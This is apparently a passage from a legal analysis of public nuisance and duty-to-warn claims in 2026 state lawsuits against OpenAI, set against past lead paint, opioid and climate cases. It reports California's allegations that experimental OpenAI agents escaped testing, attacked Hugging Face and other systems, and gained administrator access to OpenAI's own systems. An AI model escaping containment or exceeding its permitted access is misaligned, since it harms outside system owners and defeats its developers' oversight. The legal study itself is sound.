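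The legal grounds appear to combine consumer protection and nuisance. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* classifies the motion under unfair and deceptive trade practices. In *Vinyas's Shortform*, a comparison of the states' suits on the online forum LessWrong, Vinyas (2026) reports that Florida also cites the hacking incidents in its public nuisance argument. The best known of these incidents happened in July, so the June complaint could not have mentioned it.

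The motion goes well beyond what Florida requested in June, when it sought remedies concerning children's data, misleading claims, missing warnings and money, but none concerning new models. A judge normally grants a temporary injunction only if the plaintiff is likely to win and would suffer harm in the meantime that money cannot repair. The hacking incidents help Florida show urgency, but they are poor evidence that ChatGPT gives teenagers dangerous advice. A ban on offering ChatGPT to minors follows from the June complaint, but a halt to new models needs a separate argument about a different hazard.

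Florida is also asking a county court to govern the research of a company based in San Francisco. The US Supreme Court's paper mill decision, which weighed against Baltimore's climate suit, raised a concern about one state setting rules for another. That concern applies here, although the decision interpreted the Clean Water Act and does not govern AI. New Mexico's judge could limit his order to young people in New Mexico, but a court cannot stop the development of a new model only in Florida.

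OpenAI announced a voluntary pause in training its most capable models three days before Uthmeier filed the motion, and the pause ended on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). OpenAI could cite the pause as evidence that no order is necessary. Uthmeier could answer that OpenAI is free to end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses, as it did less than a week after the announcement. Digital Policy Alert lists his motion as still under deliberation.

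### The attack on Hugging Face

California's suit centres on a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked the platform for about two and a half days, with hundreds of agents coordinating their actions. Headwaters Wire gives the state's figures as roughly 700 attacking agents and 17,600 hostile actions. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

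Bonta alleges many other incidents, including attacks on databases of widely used code, on public information websites and on foreign government databases that hold health information. He also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing.

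If the state has reported that admission correctly, there is little reason to doubt that the incidents happened. But the number of incidents does not show how serious they were, since a brief visit to a forbidden website might be counted the same as the attack on Hugging Face. Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to provide the details needed to judge their severity, and that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

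California alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI builds protections into the models it releases, but Bonta alleges that it deliberately removes them or leaves them out during experiments. The company had assured the public that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight. According to Headwaters Wire, the state also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring that its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires.

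Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (also reported in Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Foreseeability matters because a defendant can sometimes escape liability for a third party's unexpected acts, and talk of "rogue" agents makes the attack sound like such an act. Bonta dismisses that talk as science fiction. He says OpenAI put models it knew to be dangerous in a test environment that could not hold them, and that no third party intervened.

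### California's claims and remedies

California is suing for public nuisance under section 3494 of the Civil Code, and under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Vinyas explains that the nuisance supports both claims, because Bonta also lists it among the practices that violate the Unfair Competition Law. The state can therefore seek an end to the hazard under section 3494 and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant under the Unfair Competition Law.

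The total penalty in California depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control and penalised both named defendants for each, they would owe $400,000. If it counted all 17,600 hostile actions against Hugging Face, they would owe $88 million. Even the larger sum is small for a company that, according to Florida, is worth over $850 billion, so court orders would matter more than penalties in California. Florida's penalties could be much larger, because its law allows up to $10,000 per violation and ChatGPT has millions of users there.

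The title of California's complaint lists only abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and "other equitable relief", which fits the state's rule against damages in such suits. However, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reported that California is also seeking damages. The state does want OpenAI to give up profits from unfair competition.

| | Florida | California |
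|---|---|---|
| Date and court | 1 June 2026, Highlands County | 16 November 2026, San Francisco |
| Named defendants | Five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman | OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC |
| Conduct at issue | Marketing and running ChatGPT | Developing and testing experimental models |
| Who suffered harm | ChatGPT users, and people whom users attacked | Owners and users of the systems that agents attacked |
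| Claims | Consumer protection, negligence, product liability, fraud and public nuisance | Unfair competition and public nuisance |
| Main remedies | Damages, penalties, changes to ChatGPT, and a halt to new models without outside guardrails | Abatement, an injunction, penalties and surrender of profits |
| OpenAI's reply | Its models encouraged the alleged gunmen to seek support | Every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem |

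### What changes when nothing is sold

California's claim resembles the town's claim against the factory owner whose tank was leaking solvent. OpenAI was using the agents for its own purposes, and the agents harmed people who had bought nothing from the company.

This makes it hard to argue that the nuisance claim is really a product liability claim, the objection that helped defeat Oklahoma's suit. OpenAI had not sold the experimental models to anyone. A coalition of attorneys general has accused OpenAI of having "released" one, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, but California alleges that the agents should have stayed inside OpenAI's research environment. A product label could not have warned Hugging Face, which was not using the product. OpenAI could have published a general notice that its experiments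 might attack any computer on the internet, but the owners of those computers could have done little in response except spend more on security. Bonta objects that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from unsafe experiments.

California also accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its safeguards, which is closer to a warning claim. But the state could prove that the testing was a nuisance even if OpenAI had never said anything about it. The cities that sued oil companies could not easily separate their claims this way, because they had made deception central to their cases in order to avoid federal law.

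The plaintiffs should be able to meet even Rhode Island's strict rule on control, because the agents were running on OpenAI's models, in its experiment, when they did the harm. OpenAI also chose the models, the safeguards and where to run the tests. The allegation that it had lost control would be a strange defence, since someone who lights a bonfire in a high wind is still responsible if they lose control of it and it spreads across a road.

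Causation is also simpler. No doctor, householder or motorist made a decision between OpenAI's conduct and the attack, so the court does not have to guess how anyone would have responded to better information. Nor does it have to divide blame for the Hugging Face attack among dozens of companies. Bonta sued four months after the attack, so the objection to liability for decades-old conduct does not apply. Section 230 and the First Amendment, which limited the New Mexico order against Meta, have little to do with breaking into computers, though they may matter in Florida, where the alleged harm came through conversations. Because OpenAI is based in California, Bonta is not trying to regulate a business in another state.

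Bonta will have more trouble showing that OpenAI interfered with a public right. Hugging Face is a private company, and a court like Rhode Island's might treat each break-in as a private injury to the computers' owner. California's nuisance statute is more helpful because it covers obstruction of the free use of property, and Vinyas reports that Bonta relies on that wording. But the nuisance must also affect a neighbourhood or a considerable number of people at the same time, and one company alone does not meet that test.

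Bonta can point to the many people who depend on the systems the agents attacked. He can also argue that the nuisance is OpenAI's unsafe testing, which endangers everyone with a computer connected to the internet. The second argument is more promising because it fits the remedy. The attack was over in July, but a judge can still order OpenAI to correct the conditions that allowed it, just as California officials could abate a fire hazard before a fire.

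If the nuisance is a continuing danger, Bonta has to prove that the danger still exists. More than 80 losses of control would show that the Hugging Face incident was not a freak accident, but OpenAI could answer that it has since improved its safeguards. California also fears that agents could interfere with "power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospital systems, and financial institutions" (quoted by Barmann from NPR's account of the complaint). A court would need evidence of how likely such interference is, because almost any powerful technology could cause a disaster under some circumstances.

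OpenAI also has a reasonable argument that its testing has social utility. A developer has to test a model to find out whether it can break into computers, and a test with all the safeguards on might reveal little. Banning tests with reduced safeguards could make the public less safe. California can accept this and still object to running the tests in an insecure environment without proper monitoring. The court would then have to decide what precautions were reasonable, much as it would in a negligence case.

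The state's allegations also leave open whether OpenAI knew about the warning signs. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped, which could mean that it knew about the signs or that it carelessly failed to notice them. Unlike the lead paint companies, OpenAI could be liable without actual knowledge, because a claim over its own tests can rest on negligence. But proof that it had ignored the signs would make the state's case much stronger.

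OpenAI's own safety policy could supply the clear standard that Maryland's highest court said nuisance law fails to give businesses. OpenAI can hardly claim that it had no notice of a monitoring requirement it wrote. But if courts use published commitments in this way, a developer that promises careful monitoring will be easier to sue than one that promises nothing, and companies will have a reason to make vaguer promises.

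California has been rather vague about what OpenAI should do. Vinyas calls its requests for an injunction and abatement "somewhat underspecified" and notes that other states have asked for specific measures, such as disclosure of incidents. A broad request lets the judge fit the order to the evidence, but it gives OpenAI little idea of what would satisfy the state. Garrett Baker, replying to Vinyas, doubted the suit would move fast enough to have any effect unless California sought a preliminary injunction. California's lead paint case took 19 years to settle, and if this suit took as long, any model OpenAI is testing now would be obsolete well before it ended.

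### OpenAI's reply to California

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over misalignment, a problem he said every major AI laboratory has identified, Barmann reported. Misalignment is AI behaviour that departs from what people intended. Pusateri said that OpenAI took the problem seriously and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. That account is hard to reconcile with the allegation that the company obstructed the investigation.

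The first part of this reply is a weak legal defence and may even help California. If every major laboratory has identified the problem, OpenAI will struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. Nuisance law also does not excuse a polluter just because others pollute. OpenAI could defend itself by showing that its precautions were reasonable, but it cannot prove that merely by pointing out that other companies have the same problem.

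The reply is better as a policy argument. An order against OpenAI would leave its competitors free to run similar tests, while Congress could set rules for the whole industry. But according to Barmann, a comprehensive AI bill had not passed by the time California sued, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The eight states' suits

OpenAI had made a similar argument in October, when it said it wanted AI policies for the whole industry and "not just one company" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It was responding to suits that Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia had filed on 14 October. It also cited its parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users. The states sued separately in their own courts, but they share the same outside lawyers and their complaints contain many identical passages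 (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

These suits are much closer to Florida's than to California's. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe when it was not, especially for children. They also cite the Hugging Face attack, but Vinyas observes that most of the other states' suits present such incidents mainly as something OpenAI hid from its users. Iowa's suit comes closest to California's because it has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

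Arkansas is probably the only one of the eight states to argue public nuisance. Vinyas mentions a nuisance argument by Arkansas that invokes the agent incidents, but none by the other seven. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) describes the suits as alleging violations of consumer protection laws, and Bernard and Hendrix add that some, such as Montana's, include privacy claims. Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and a pause in testing advanced models, according to Stan's *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (2026).

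The other states may not need nuisance claims to address their complaints about ChatGPT. Consumer protection law gives them penalties and court orders without requiring them to identify a public right, and in New Mexico it produced far more money than nuisance did. Consumer protection law fits the Hugging Face attack less well, because the harm did not depend on anything OpenAI had told consumers. Xinhua reported that some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values. A judge may doubt that false statements about a chatbot justify such a broad order.

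### The nonprofits' suit

On 12 November, four days before California sued, the nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked a San Francisco court for an even broader order. They are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on that law alone and seeks an injunction rather than money. The nonprofits contend that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and so "must be stopped".

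Much of their evidence comes from the companies' own warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Anthropic has also told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Such statements make it hard for the companies to deny knowing of a serious risk. But a forecast of catastrophe does not show which of a company's current practices are unlawful. An order to stop developing frontier AI also needs much more justification than an order to monitor tests properly.

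The nonprofits had a good reason not to sue for public nuisance: they would have had to prove a special injury, and the catastrophe they describe threatens everyone in the same way. Hugging Face would have a better chance, because the agents attacked its own systems. The Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. A future catastrophe has not yet cost the nonprofits anything, so they will need to show a more ordinary loss. Bonta does not have to meet either requirement, because he is suing on behalf of the people of California.

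## What separated the claims that succeeded from those that failed

Judges hearing the suits against OpenAI can draw on about twenty years of conflicting decisions. The table compares the main cases on the points that have divided the courts. "Undecided" means that no court has ruled on the point, or that the case ended on another ground.

| Case | Public right | Control | Wrongful act alleged | Causation | Displacement or bar by statute | Remedy sought or won | Result |
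|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey towns, lead paint | Doubted | Required, absent | Selling paint without warnings | Undecided | State law made owners responsible | Clean-up and treatment costs | Dismissed, 2007 |
| Rhode Island, lead paint | Rejected | Required, absent | Selling lead pigment | Accepted by jury | None | Clean-up | Verdict reversed, 2008 |
| California governments, lead paint | Accepted | Not required | Knowingly promoting indoor use | Inferred up to 1950 | None | Abatement fund | Mostly upheld, 2017; settled |
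| Oklahoma, Johnson & Johnson | Rejected | Required, absent | Misleading marketing | Accepted at trial | None | $465 million for public programmes | Reversed, 2021 |
| California governments, opioid makers | Undecided | Undecided | Misleading marketing | Not proved | None | Nothing | Lost at trial, 2021 |
| San Francisco, Walgreens | Accepted | Over its pharmacies | Not checking suspicious prescriptions | Accepted | None | About $230 million | Liable, 2022; settled |
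| Ohio counties, pharmacies | Accepted at trial | Over their pharmacies | Careless dispensing | Accepted by jury | State product liability law | $650.6 million for abatement | Vacated, 2025 |
| Huntington and Cabell County, distributors | Possible, a federal court predicted | Over shipments | Oversupply | Judge blamed doctors' prescribing | None | $2.6 billion sought | Lost at trial, 2022 and 2026 |
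| Anne Arundel County, pharmacies and benefit managers | Rejected | Undecided | Ignoring signs of misuse | Undecided | None, but regulation counted against the claim | Nothing | Rejected, 2026 |
| Baltimore, opioid distributors | Accepted at trial | Over shipments | Unreasonable distribution | Accepted for 19.92% of the harm | None | About $152 million | Vacated, 2026 |
| Eight states, power companies | Undecided | Over their own emissions | Emitting carbon dioxide | Undecided | Clean Air Act | Caps on emissions | Rejected, 2011 |
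| Kivalina, energy companies | Undecided | Undecided | Emitting greenhouse gases | Undecided | Clean Air Act | Cost of moving the village | Rejected, 2012 |
| New York City, oil companies | Undecided | Undecided | Producing and selling fuel | Undecided | Federal law | Damages | Rejected, 2021 |
| Honolulu, oil companies | Undecided | Undecided | Deception | Undecided | None found | Undecided | Allowed to proceed, 2023 |
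| Boulder, oil companies | Undecided | Undecided | Selling fuel and deception | Undecided | Before the US Supreme Court | Undecided | Pending |
| Maryland governments, oil companies | Assumed | Undecided | Concealment | Doubted | Federal law | Nothing | Dismissed, 2026 |
| Smith, New Zealand companies | Undecided | Undecided | Emitting greenhouse gases | Left for trial | 2026 statute | Nothing | Restored by court, 2024; ended by Parliament |
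| New Mexico, Meta | Accepted | Continuing | Harmful design and poor disclosure | Accepted | Section 230 limited the order | $567 million and design changes | Liable, 2026; Meta plans to appeal |
| Florida, OpenAI | Undecided | Continuing | Marketing and running ChatGPT | Undecided | Undecided | Damages, penalties and orders | Pending |
| California, OpenAI | Undecided | Over its own tests | Unsafe testing | Undecided | Undecided | Abatement, penalties and orders | Pending |

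### Which differences matter

A statutory bar predicts failure most reliably, though partly by definition. Ohio provides better evidence of its effect because the law changed between two decisions of the same court. According to Kendrick, Ohio's Supreme Court reinstated Cincinnati's nuisance claim against gun makers in 2002. The legislature then abolished nuisance claims over products, and in 2024 the court ruled against the counties suing pharmacies. Monsanto had also invoked the new law against the state's suit over PCBs, industrial chemicals it stopped making in 1977 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2018).

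Claims also failed wherever a state's highest court refused to recognise a public right. This only partly explains the failures, because a public right is a legal conclusion rather than a fact about the hazard, and courts in Rhode Island and California defined it differently for lead paint. State statutes account for only part of that disagreement, since New Jersey's is about as broad as California's, yet its highest court rejected a lead paint claim. Even where a court recognises the right, a claim can fail on the evidence, as Huntington's did.

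The defendant's actual control over the hazard is a poor predictor of whether a claim succeeds. California's paint companies lost even though they had no control over the hazard. The power companies controlled their own emissions, but they won because of the Clean Air Act. Pharmacies and distributors could stop particular opioid pills from being supplied, yet most of the judgments against them did not last. Control matters mainly in states that require it for a claim.

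Proof of misconduct helps a government much more at trial than on appeal. The governments that won at trial generally proved misconduct beyond the sale of a dangerous product. Paint companies recommended lead paint for interiors, Walgreens did not check suspicious prescriptions, and Meta kept running features that its own research had linked to harm. Oklahoma also proved misleading marketing at trial, but it lost on appeal.

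Causation has mattered mostly at trial. The California suit against opioid makers failed for lack of it, while the highest courts usually rejected claims for other reasons. Whether a claim succeeded had little to do with the remedy sought. Eight states sought emission caps and the village of Kivalina sought money, and both suits failed because the Clean Air Act displaced their federal common-law claims.

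The level of the court predicts the result better than most of the factors in the table. Trial courts found defendants liable in Rhode Island, California, Oklahoma, Ohio, Maryland and New Mexico. No state supreme court in these cases has upheld a nuisance judgment over a product after a trial. California's lead paint judgment survived appeal, but in an intermediate court. Hawaii's and Colorado's highest courts let climate suits continue, but those rulings came before trial and concerned whether federal law barred the claims. One likely reason for the split between trial courts and supreme courts is that a trial judge hears months of evidence about particular companies, while a supreme court has to write a rule for every company. In the Oklahoma and Maryland opinions, the judges worried about extending liability to sugar producers, car makers and fast-food restaurants, which were not defendants.

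Settlements make any count of wins and losses misleading. Kendrick calls the tobacco suits of the 1990s the most successful modern example of public nuisance, because the companies agreed to pay the fifty states $246 billion. Almost none of those suits reached a trial, and a federal court in Texas rejected that state's nuisance claim in 1997. Texas still obtained a settlement because its case included other claims.

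### Whether product claims belong in nuisance law

Scholars disagree about whether the losing claims deserved to lose. Gifford (2003), in *Public Nuisance as a Mass Products Liability Tort*, argued that for more than 900 years nuisance law had not allowed suits against product makers, and that making and selling a product rarely, if ever, violates a public right. If he is right on both points, a court that allows such a suit is creating a new tort. *Game Over?*, an article from the defence law firm Lewis Rice, accuses governments of using nuisance to dodge rules about product identification, causation and filing deadlines.

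Kendrick disputes the history, pointing out that William Sheppard's list of nuisances included sellers of bad food and medicine, and Blackstone's included makers and sellers of fireworks. Blackstone also thought that the same conduct, such as a trade that gave off foul smells, could wrong both a neighbour and the public. The two lists are good evidence against the claim that nuisance law never covered products. They are weaker evidence that selling a lawful and useful product can be a nuisance, because the food and medicine were unfit to consume and a statute had already declared fireworks a nuisance.

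California's lead paint case supports the complaint that public nuisance claims avoid the rules of product liability, since the governments did not have to identify whose paint was in a house or meet the usual deadlines. Kendrick answers that product liability suits leave out much of the harm, because a claim over one overdose death does not cover what an epidemic costs a county. She adds that individual opioid suits mostly failed even after evidence of fraud emerged. Purdue blamed the plaintiffs for their addiction, and some states bar people from recovering for injuries connected to their own crimes. Some of those suits may have deserved to fail, but their record makes it hard to accept the Third Restatement's claim that product liability law handles mass harms better.

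Merrill (2011), in *Is Public Nuisance a Tort?*, argues that public nuisance is closer to criminal law than to tort because it protects the public rather than individuals. He concludes that legislatures should define each nuisance and say who may sue, and that judges should read old nuisance statutes narrowly. Oklahoma's highest court came close to this approach when it limited a 1910 statute to the kinds of nuisance its earlier cases had recognised. Bullock (2022), in *Public Nuisance is a Tort*, replies that the common law has long treated public nuisance as a tort for which individuals can sue.

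Classifying public nuisance as a tort or a public action settles fairly little. William Prosser thought every public nuisance had to be a crime, but according to Kendrick he was open to using general nuisance statutes against new problems if the remedy was abatement. California's lead paint fund might meet that condition, but Baltimore's damages would not.

In *When Products Interfere*, Maury (2026) proposes that courts stop arguing about what a public right is and ask whether a product, or the conduct of someone supplying it, unreasonably interferes with the public. He identifies three forms of interference from a survey of past cases. His test would direct attention to the company's conduct, which has supplied the best trial evidence. But he judges unreasonableness by both the consequences of conduct and the duties people owe each other. These standards can conflict, and a company would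 still have trouble predicting which one a judge would favour.

### Fair notice

In *The New Public Nuisance*, Merrill (2023) is mainly concerned with predictability. He argues that the rule of law requires legal duties to be clear enough for people to follow, and that a duty not to interfere unreasonably with a common right gives them almost no guidance. He points to the Second Restatement's own concession that, outside the traditional categories and statutes, a court "is acting without an established and recognized standard". For example, a lawyer could not safely promise a phone maker that nobody would sue it over distracted drivers.

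California's lead paint case is Merrill's best example, because the companies were held liable for advertisements that were up to a century old. The pharmacy cases help him much less, since drug regulations already required pharmacists to investigate suspicious prescriptions and the pharmacies could hardly claim surprise. Kendrick cites a similar case from 2020, in which an Illinois judge used nuisance law to order McDonald's restaurants to follow existing COVID-19 rules.

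Kendrick also argues that the duty behind public nuisance is familiar from ordinary tort law. A lorry driver who has to abandon a trailer in the road must take reasonable care to protect other drivers, even if leaving it there was reasonable and he cannot move it. Similarly, a company that behaved reasonably when it sold a product may have to act once it learns that the product endangers the public. On this argument, the company can owe the duty even if it no longer controls the product, contrary to the courts that require control, and it has notice of the duty once it learns of the danger.

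Merrill replies that every driver knows a stalled vehicle is dangerous, whereas the new nuisance suits rest on no such shared understanding. He has a point about what the duty requires, because putting out flares is an obvious precaution, but it is much less obvious what a company should do about a product that millions of people already own.

Under Kendrick's theory, a warning would sometimes be enough. One of her examples is a golfer who must shout when another player walks into the path of his ball. A company that discovered a danger late and promptly told everyone might likewise have done enough, even if the hazard remained. She says courts have not settled this, because it is hard to find a defendant in recent suits that responded so well. Her theory also requires only reasonable steps from each company, so it fits the Baltimore trial judge's decision to charge distributors for a share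 of the harm better than the California court's decision to make each paint company responsible for the whole cost.

Legislatures could remove the problem of notice by statute. Merrill accepts that a statute declaring the production of cigarettes or opioids a nuisance would be clear enough, but he thinks no reasonable legislature would pass one. New York and Maryland have passed narrower laws that apply to improper conduct by gun companies, not to every gun sale. Such laws give businesses far better warning than a general ban on unreasonable interference.

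### Who should make the rules

Merrill's other main objection is that elected bodies should settle disagreements about what is in the public interest. He quotes California's Supreme Court, which said in a 1941 case about a gambling house that legislatures should define public nuisances. He says the court overturned the attorney general's attempt to shut the business down, but Kendrick reports that the court let the complaint proceed under the state's general nuisance statute. If she is right, the case undermines the narrow reading of such statutes that Merrill recommends.

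He also doubts that large awards produce good policy. Opioids are indispensable for severe pain, and regulators, corrupt doctors, smugglers and some users share the blame for the epidemic. He fears that companies will stop selling the drugs, when patients instead need better control over prescribing.

This objection applies well to the 2004 suit against power companies, because the states wanted a judge to set emission limits. It is a poor fit for lead paint because the government had already decided that the product was too dangerous for homes, and the remaining question was who should pay to make the old paint safe.

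Kendrick concedes Merrill's points that attorneys general and judges can end up making law without the legislature, and that a state might neglect its own duties and later sue a company for the result. A New York jury dealt with the second problem in 2021 by assigning 10% of the responsibility for an opioid nuisance to the state, which was supposed to monitor excessive prescriptions.

She defends nuisance suits as a second-best tool for when regulation fails. *Reforming Public Interest Tort Law to Redress Public Health Epidemics* (Rustad and Koenig, 2011) takes the same position. Her main example is opioids. The Food and Drug Administration let Purdue market OxyContin as less prone to abuse without clinical evidence, and the Drug Enforcement Administration approved a dramatic increase in oxycodone production between 2003 and 2013. Regulators also cannot work properly if companies give them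 false information. In 2020 Purdue pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States and admitted that it had misled the Drug Enforcement Administration for at least ten years.

Merrill answers that there is now wide public demand for reform and regulators are correcting their mistakes. That is a reasonable argument about future prescriptions, but it leaves open who should pay to treat people already addicted.

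The harder problem is telling a regulator's failure from its decision to accept a risk. Federal courts dismissed COVID-19 nuisance suits over an Amazon warehouse and a meatpacking plant because a federal agency was responsible for workplace safety. The doctrine they applied required only that the agency *could* act. Kendrick would have courts use Sharkey's approach to examine what the regulator actually did. This would give a strong defence to a company that disclosed everything and followed the regulator's considered decision, but not to one that hid the danger.

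### Attorneys general and lawyers paid from the proceeds

Since the tobacco suits, governments have often hired private law firms in return for a share of any money recovered. Merrill calls these arrangements joint ventures and argues that they lead governments to pick defendants for their wealth rather than their guilt, suing a large drug company but not a corrupt doctor with no assets. Attorneys general gain publicity and revenue, and injury lawyers contribute to their election campaigns. The Oklahoma trial gives him some support, since Johnson & Johnson's drugs made up only 3% of the state's opioid prescriptions. But Oklahoma had also sued Purdue, a much more obvious target, and Purdue settled before trial.

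Kendrick replies that many public offices could not afford these cases alone and that the private lawyers bear the cost when a suit fails, as most suits do. In the $26 billion settlement with Johnson & Johnson and three distributors, fees and costs came to $2.3 billion, or just under 9%.

Courts have also limited how governments use private lawyers. In 2003 a Rhode Island judge rejected an agreement in the lead paint case that let private lawyers decide whom to sue and for what. California's Supreme Court called contingency fees for lawyers representing the government "antithetical to the standard of neutrality" in 1985, but in the state's own lead paint case in 2010 it allowed them if government lawyers supervised the work. Kendrick also proposes making the contracts public, which would help, although they could not show who actually chose the defendants.

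How governments spend the money is at least as serious a problem. A federal audit found that between 2000 and 2005 states put 30% of their tobacco money into health care, 22.9% into budget shortfalls and only 3.5% into tobacco control. A later study found that states receiving more of the money tended to have weaker tobacco controls, though this doesn't prove the money weakened them. Gifford, in *Suing the Tobacco and Lead Pigment Industries*, doubts that such suits would provide an effective remedy even if governments won. The states' use of the tobacco money supports his view, but California's lead paint order shows that a court can tie money closely to a hazard. Kendrick wants settlements to carry similar restrictions.

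Narrowing public nuisance would not end the partnership between attorneys general and private lawyers. *State Public-Law Litigation in an Age of Polarization* treats attorneys general as part of a broader American reliance on entrepreneurial lawsuits to enforce public norms. Attorneys general can also seek very large sums under consumer protection laws, as New Mexico's penalties against Meta show. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October share outside lawyers, although most of those states do not appear to be claiming public nuisance.

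## Whether public nuisance suits frontier AI better than duties to warn

A frontier AI developer can endanger people who never bought anything from it, as OpenAI's agents did. It can also release a model that a criminal misuses, or create a risk of a disaster that has not yet happened. The table applies the elements of both claims to these three situations, assuming a state with a nuisance statute as broad as California's.

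| Element | An agent attacks outsiders during in-house testing | A criminal uses a released model for a large cyberattack | A catastrophe is possible but has not happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance: public right | Arguable if many people depend on the systems attacked | Arguable for hospitals or power, doubtful for many separate businesses | Easiest to show, because the danger threatens everyone |
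| Nuisance: unreasonable conduct | Testing in an insecure environment | Releasing the model without reasonable safeguards | Going ahead without precautions that would reduce the risk |
| Nuisance: control, where required | Present | Present if the developer hosts the model, mostly absent if users download it | Present until others have copies of the model |
| Nuisance: causation | Direct | Depends on the criminal's choice | A forecast |
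| Warning: sale of a product | None | Yes, if the court treats the model as a product | Perhaps none |
| Warning: known or knowable danger | Probably | Probably | Disputed |
| Warning: a warning would have prevented the harm | Rarely | Only if it reached defenders in time | No harm yet to prevent |
| Warning: injury | Yes | Yes, though often only financial | None, so no claim |

### An agent that escapes from a test

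A product liability claim for failure to warn applies only to products that somebody sells or distributes, as the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It therefore doesn't cover harm from a model that the developer runs internally or that a thief steals from its servers. It almost certainly doesn't cover harm from a model that the developer gives away with no commercial motive, either.

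A timely warning would also have been difficult in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI did not realise it was responsible until nearly a week afterwards, when Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI (Porcaro 2026, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*). Once a company knows it is responsible for an attack, a prompt warning can limit the damage by letting other targets change their passwords and look for intruders, but it does not prevent another escape.

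Nuisance fits this situation much better, as California's suit illustrates, but so does ordinary negligence. Ramakrishnan argues that developers already owe a general duty to take reasonable care, whether or not they sell anything. If an escaped agent damaged a company's servers, the company could sue for negligence without having to identify a public right.

Negligence, however, usually gives no remedy for purely financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts fill this gap by recognising a duty of care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. Until courts do so, nuisance has an advantage when a break-in costs its victims money but damages no property. A government can also use a nuisance suit to have the testing made safe for everyone, whereas a negligence suit mainly compensates the company that brings it.

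### A criminal who uses a released model

A duty to warn is more useful when a criminal misuses a released model, provided that the warning goes to the people who defend the likely targets. If a model is good at breaking into hospital computer systems, the hospitals' security staff can use that information, but publishing it may encourage criminals to use the model.

Anthropic did something like this in 2026. Ramakrishnan describes how it gave a model with extraordinary hacking ability to selected organisations, including some that run critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. Early access lets defenders find and fix weaknesses before criminals have the same tool. Bystanders can therefore act on a warning if it is specific, arrives early and reaches someone with the skill to use it. A dental practice doesn't have such people, though a large bank probably does.

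One legal obstacle is that courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. A federal judge in Florida held that a chatbot was a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), but a California judge ruled in 2023 that social media platforms were not.

The other obstacle, which also affects nuisance, is the criminal's own decision to attack. Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey discussed it in RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer for developers and policymakers. According to its key findings, reproduced in the blog post *AI Liability* (2024), most American courts will hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else's wrongdoing if that wrongdoing was reasonably foreseeable. Developers constantly discuss misuse and build safeguards against it, which makes it look foreseeable, but much of the feared misuse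 has never happened, which makes it look less so. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey expect states to disagree, as they have over guns.

The primer's chapter on public nuisance fills about two of its 65 pages, and none of the key findings mentions the doctrine. The findings mostly concern negligence and the precautions that would help a developer defend itself. That emphasis is understandable in a report published two years before Florida and California sued OpenAI, but it leaves out the main advantage of nuisance, that a government can sue on behalf of the whole public.

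The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that public nuisance does not apply to a manufacturer when third parties misuse a lawful product long after the sale and the manufacturer no longer controls it. This objection is reasonable for a model that people download but much weaker for one that the developer hosts, because the developer can refuse a request or close an account.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares frontier AI to other foundational technologies whose providers are almost completely protected from liability for misuse, and concludes more broadly that statutes and regulation deal with such harms better than lawsuits do. But Congress enacted Section 230, one of the best-known of these protections, so Section 230 is no reason for a judge to give AI developers similar protection without a statute.

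The argument identifies a real danger of excessive liability. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches a beginner to program so well that he later uses those skills to steal cryptocurrency. Hardly anyone would want the developer held liable for that. A nuisance court could excuse the developer by weighing the harm against the social utility of teaching, but it would have little legal guidance for distinguishing ordinary usefulness from reckless help.

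### A worked example: 200,000 small losses

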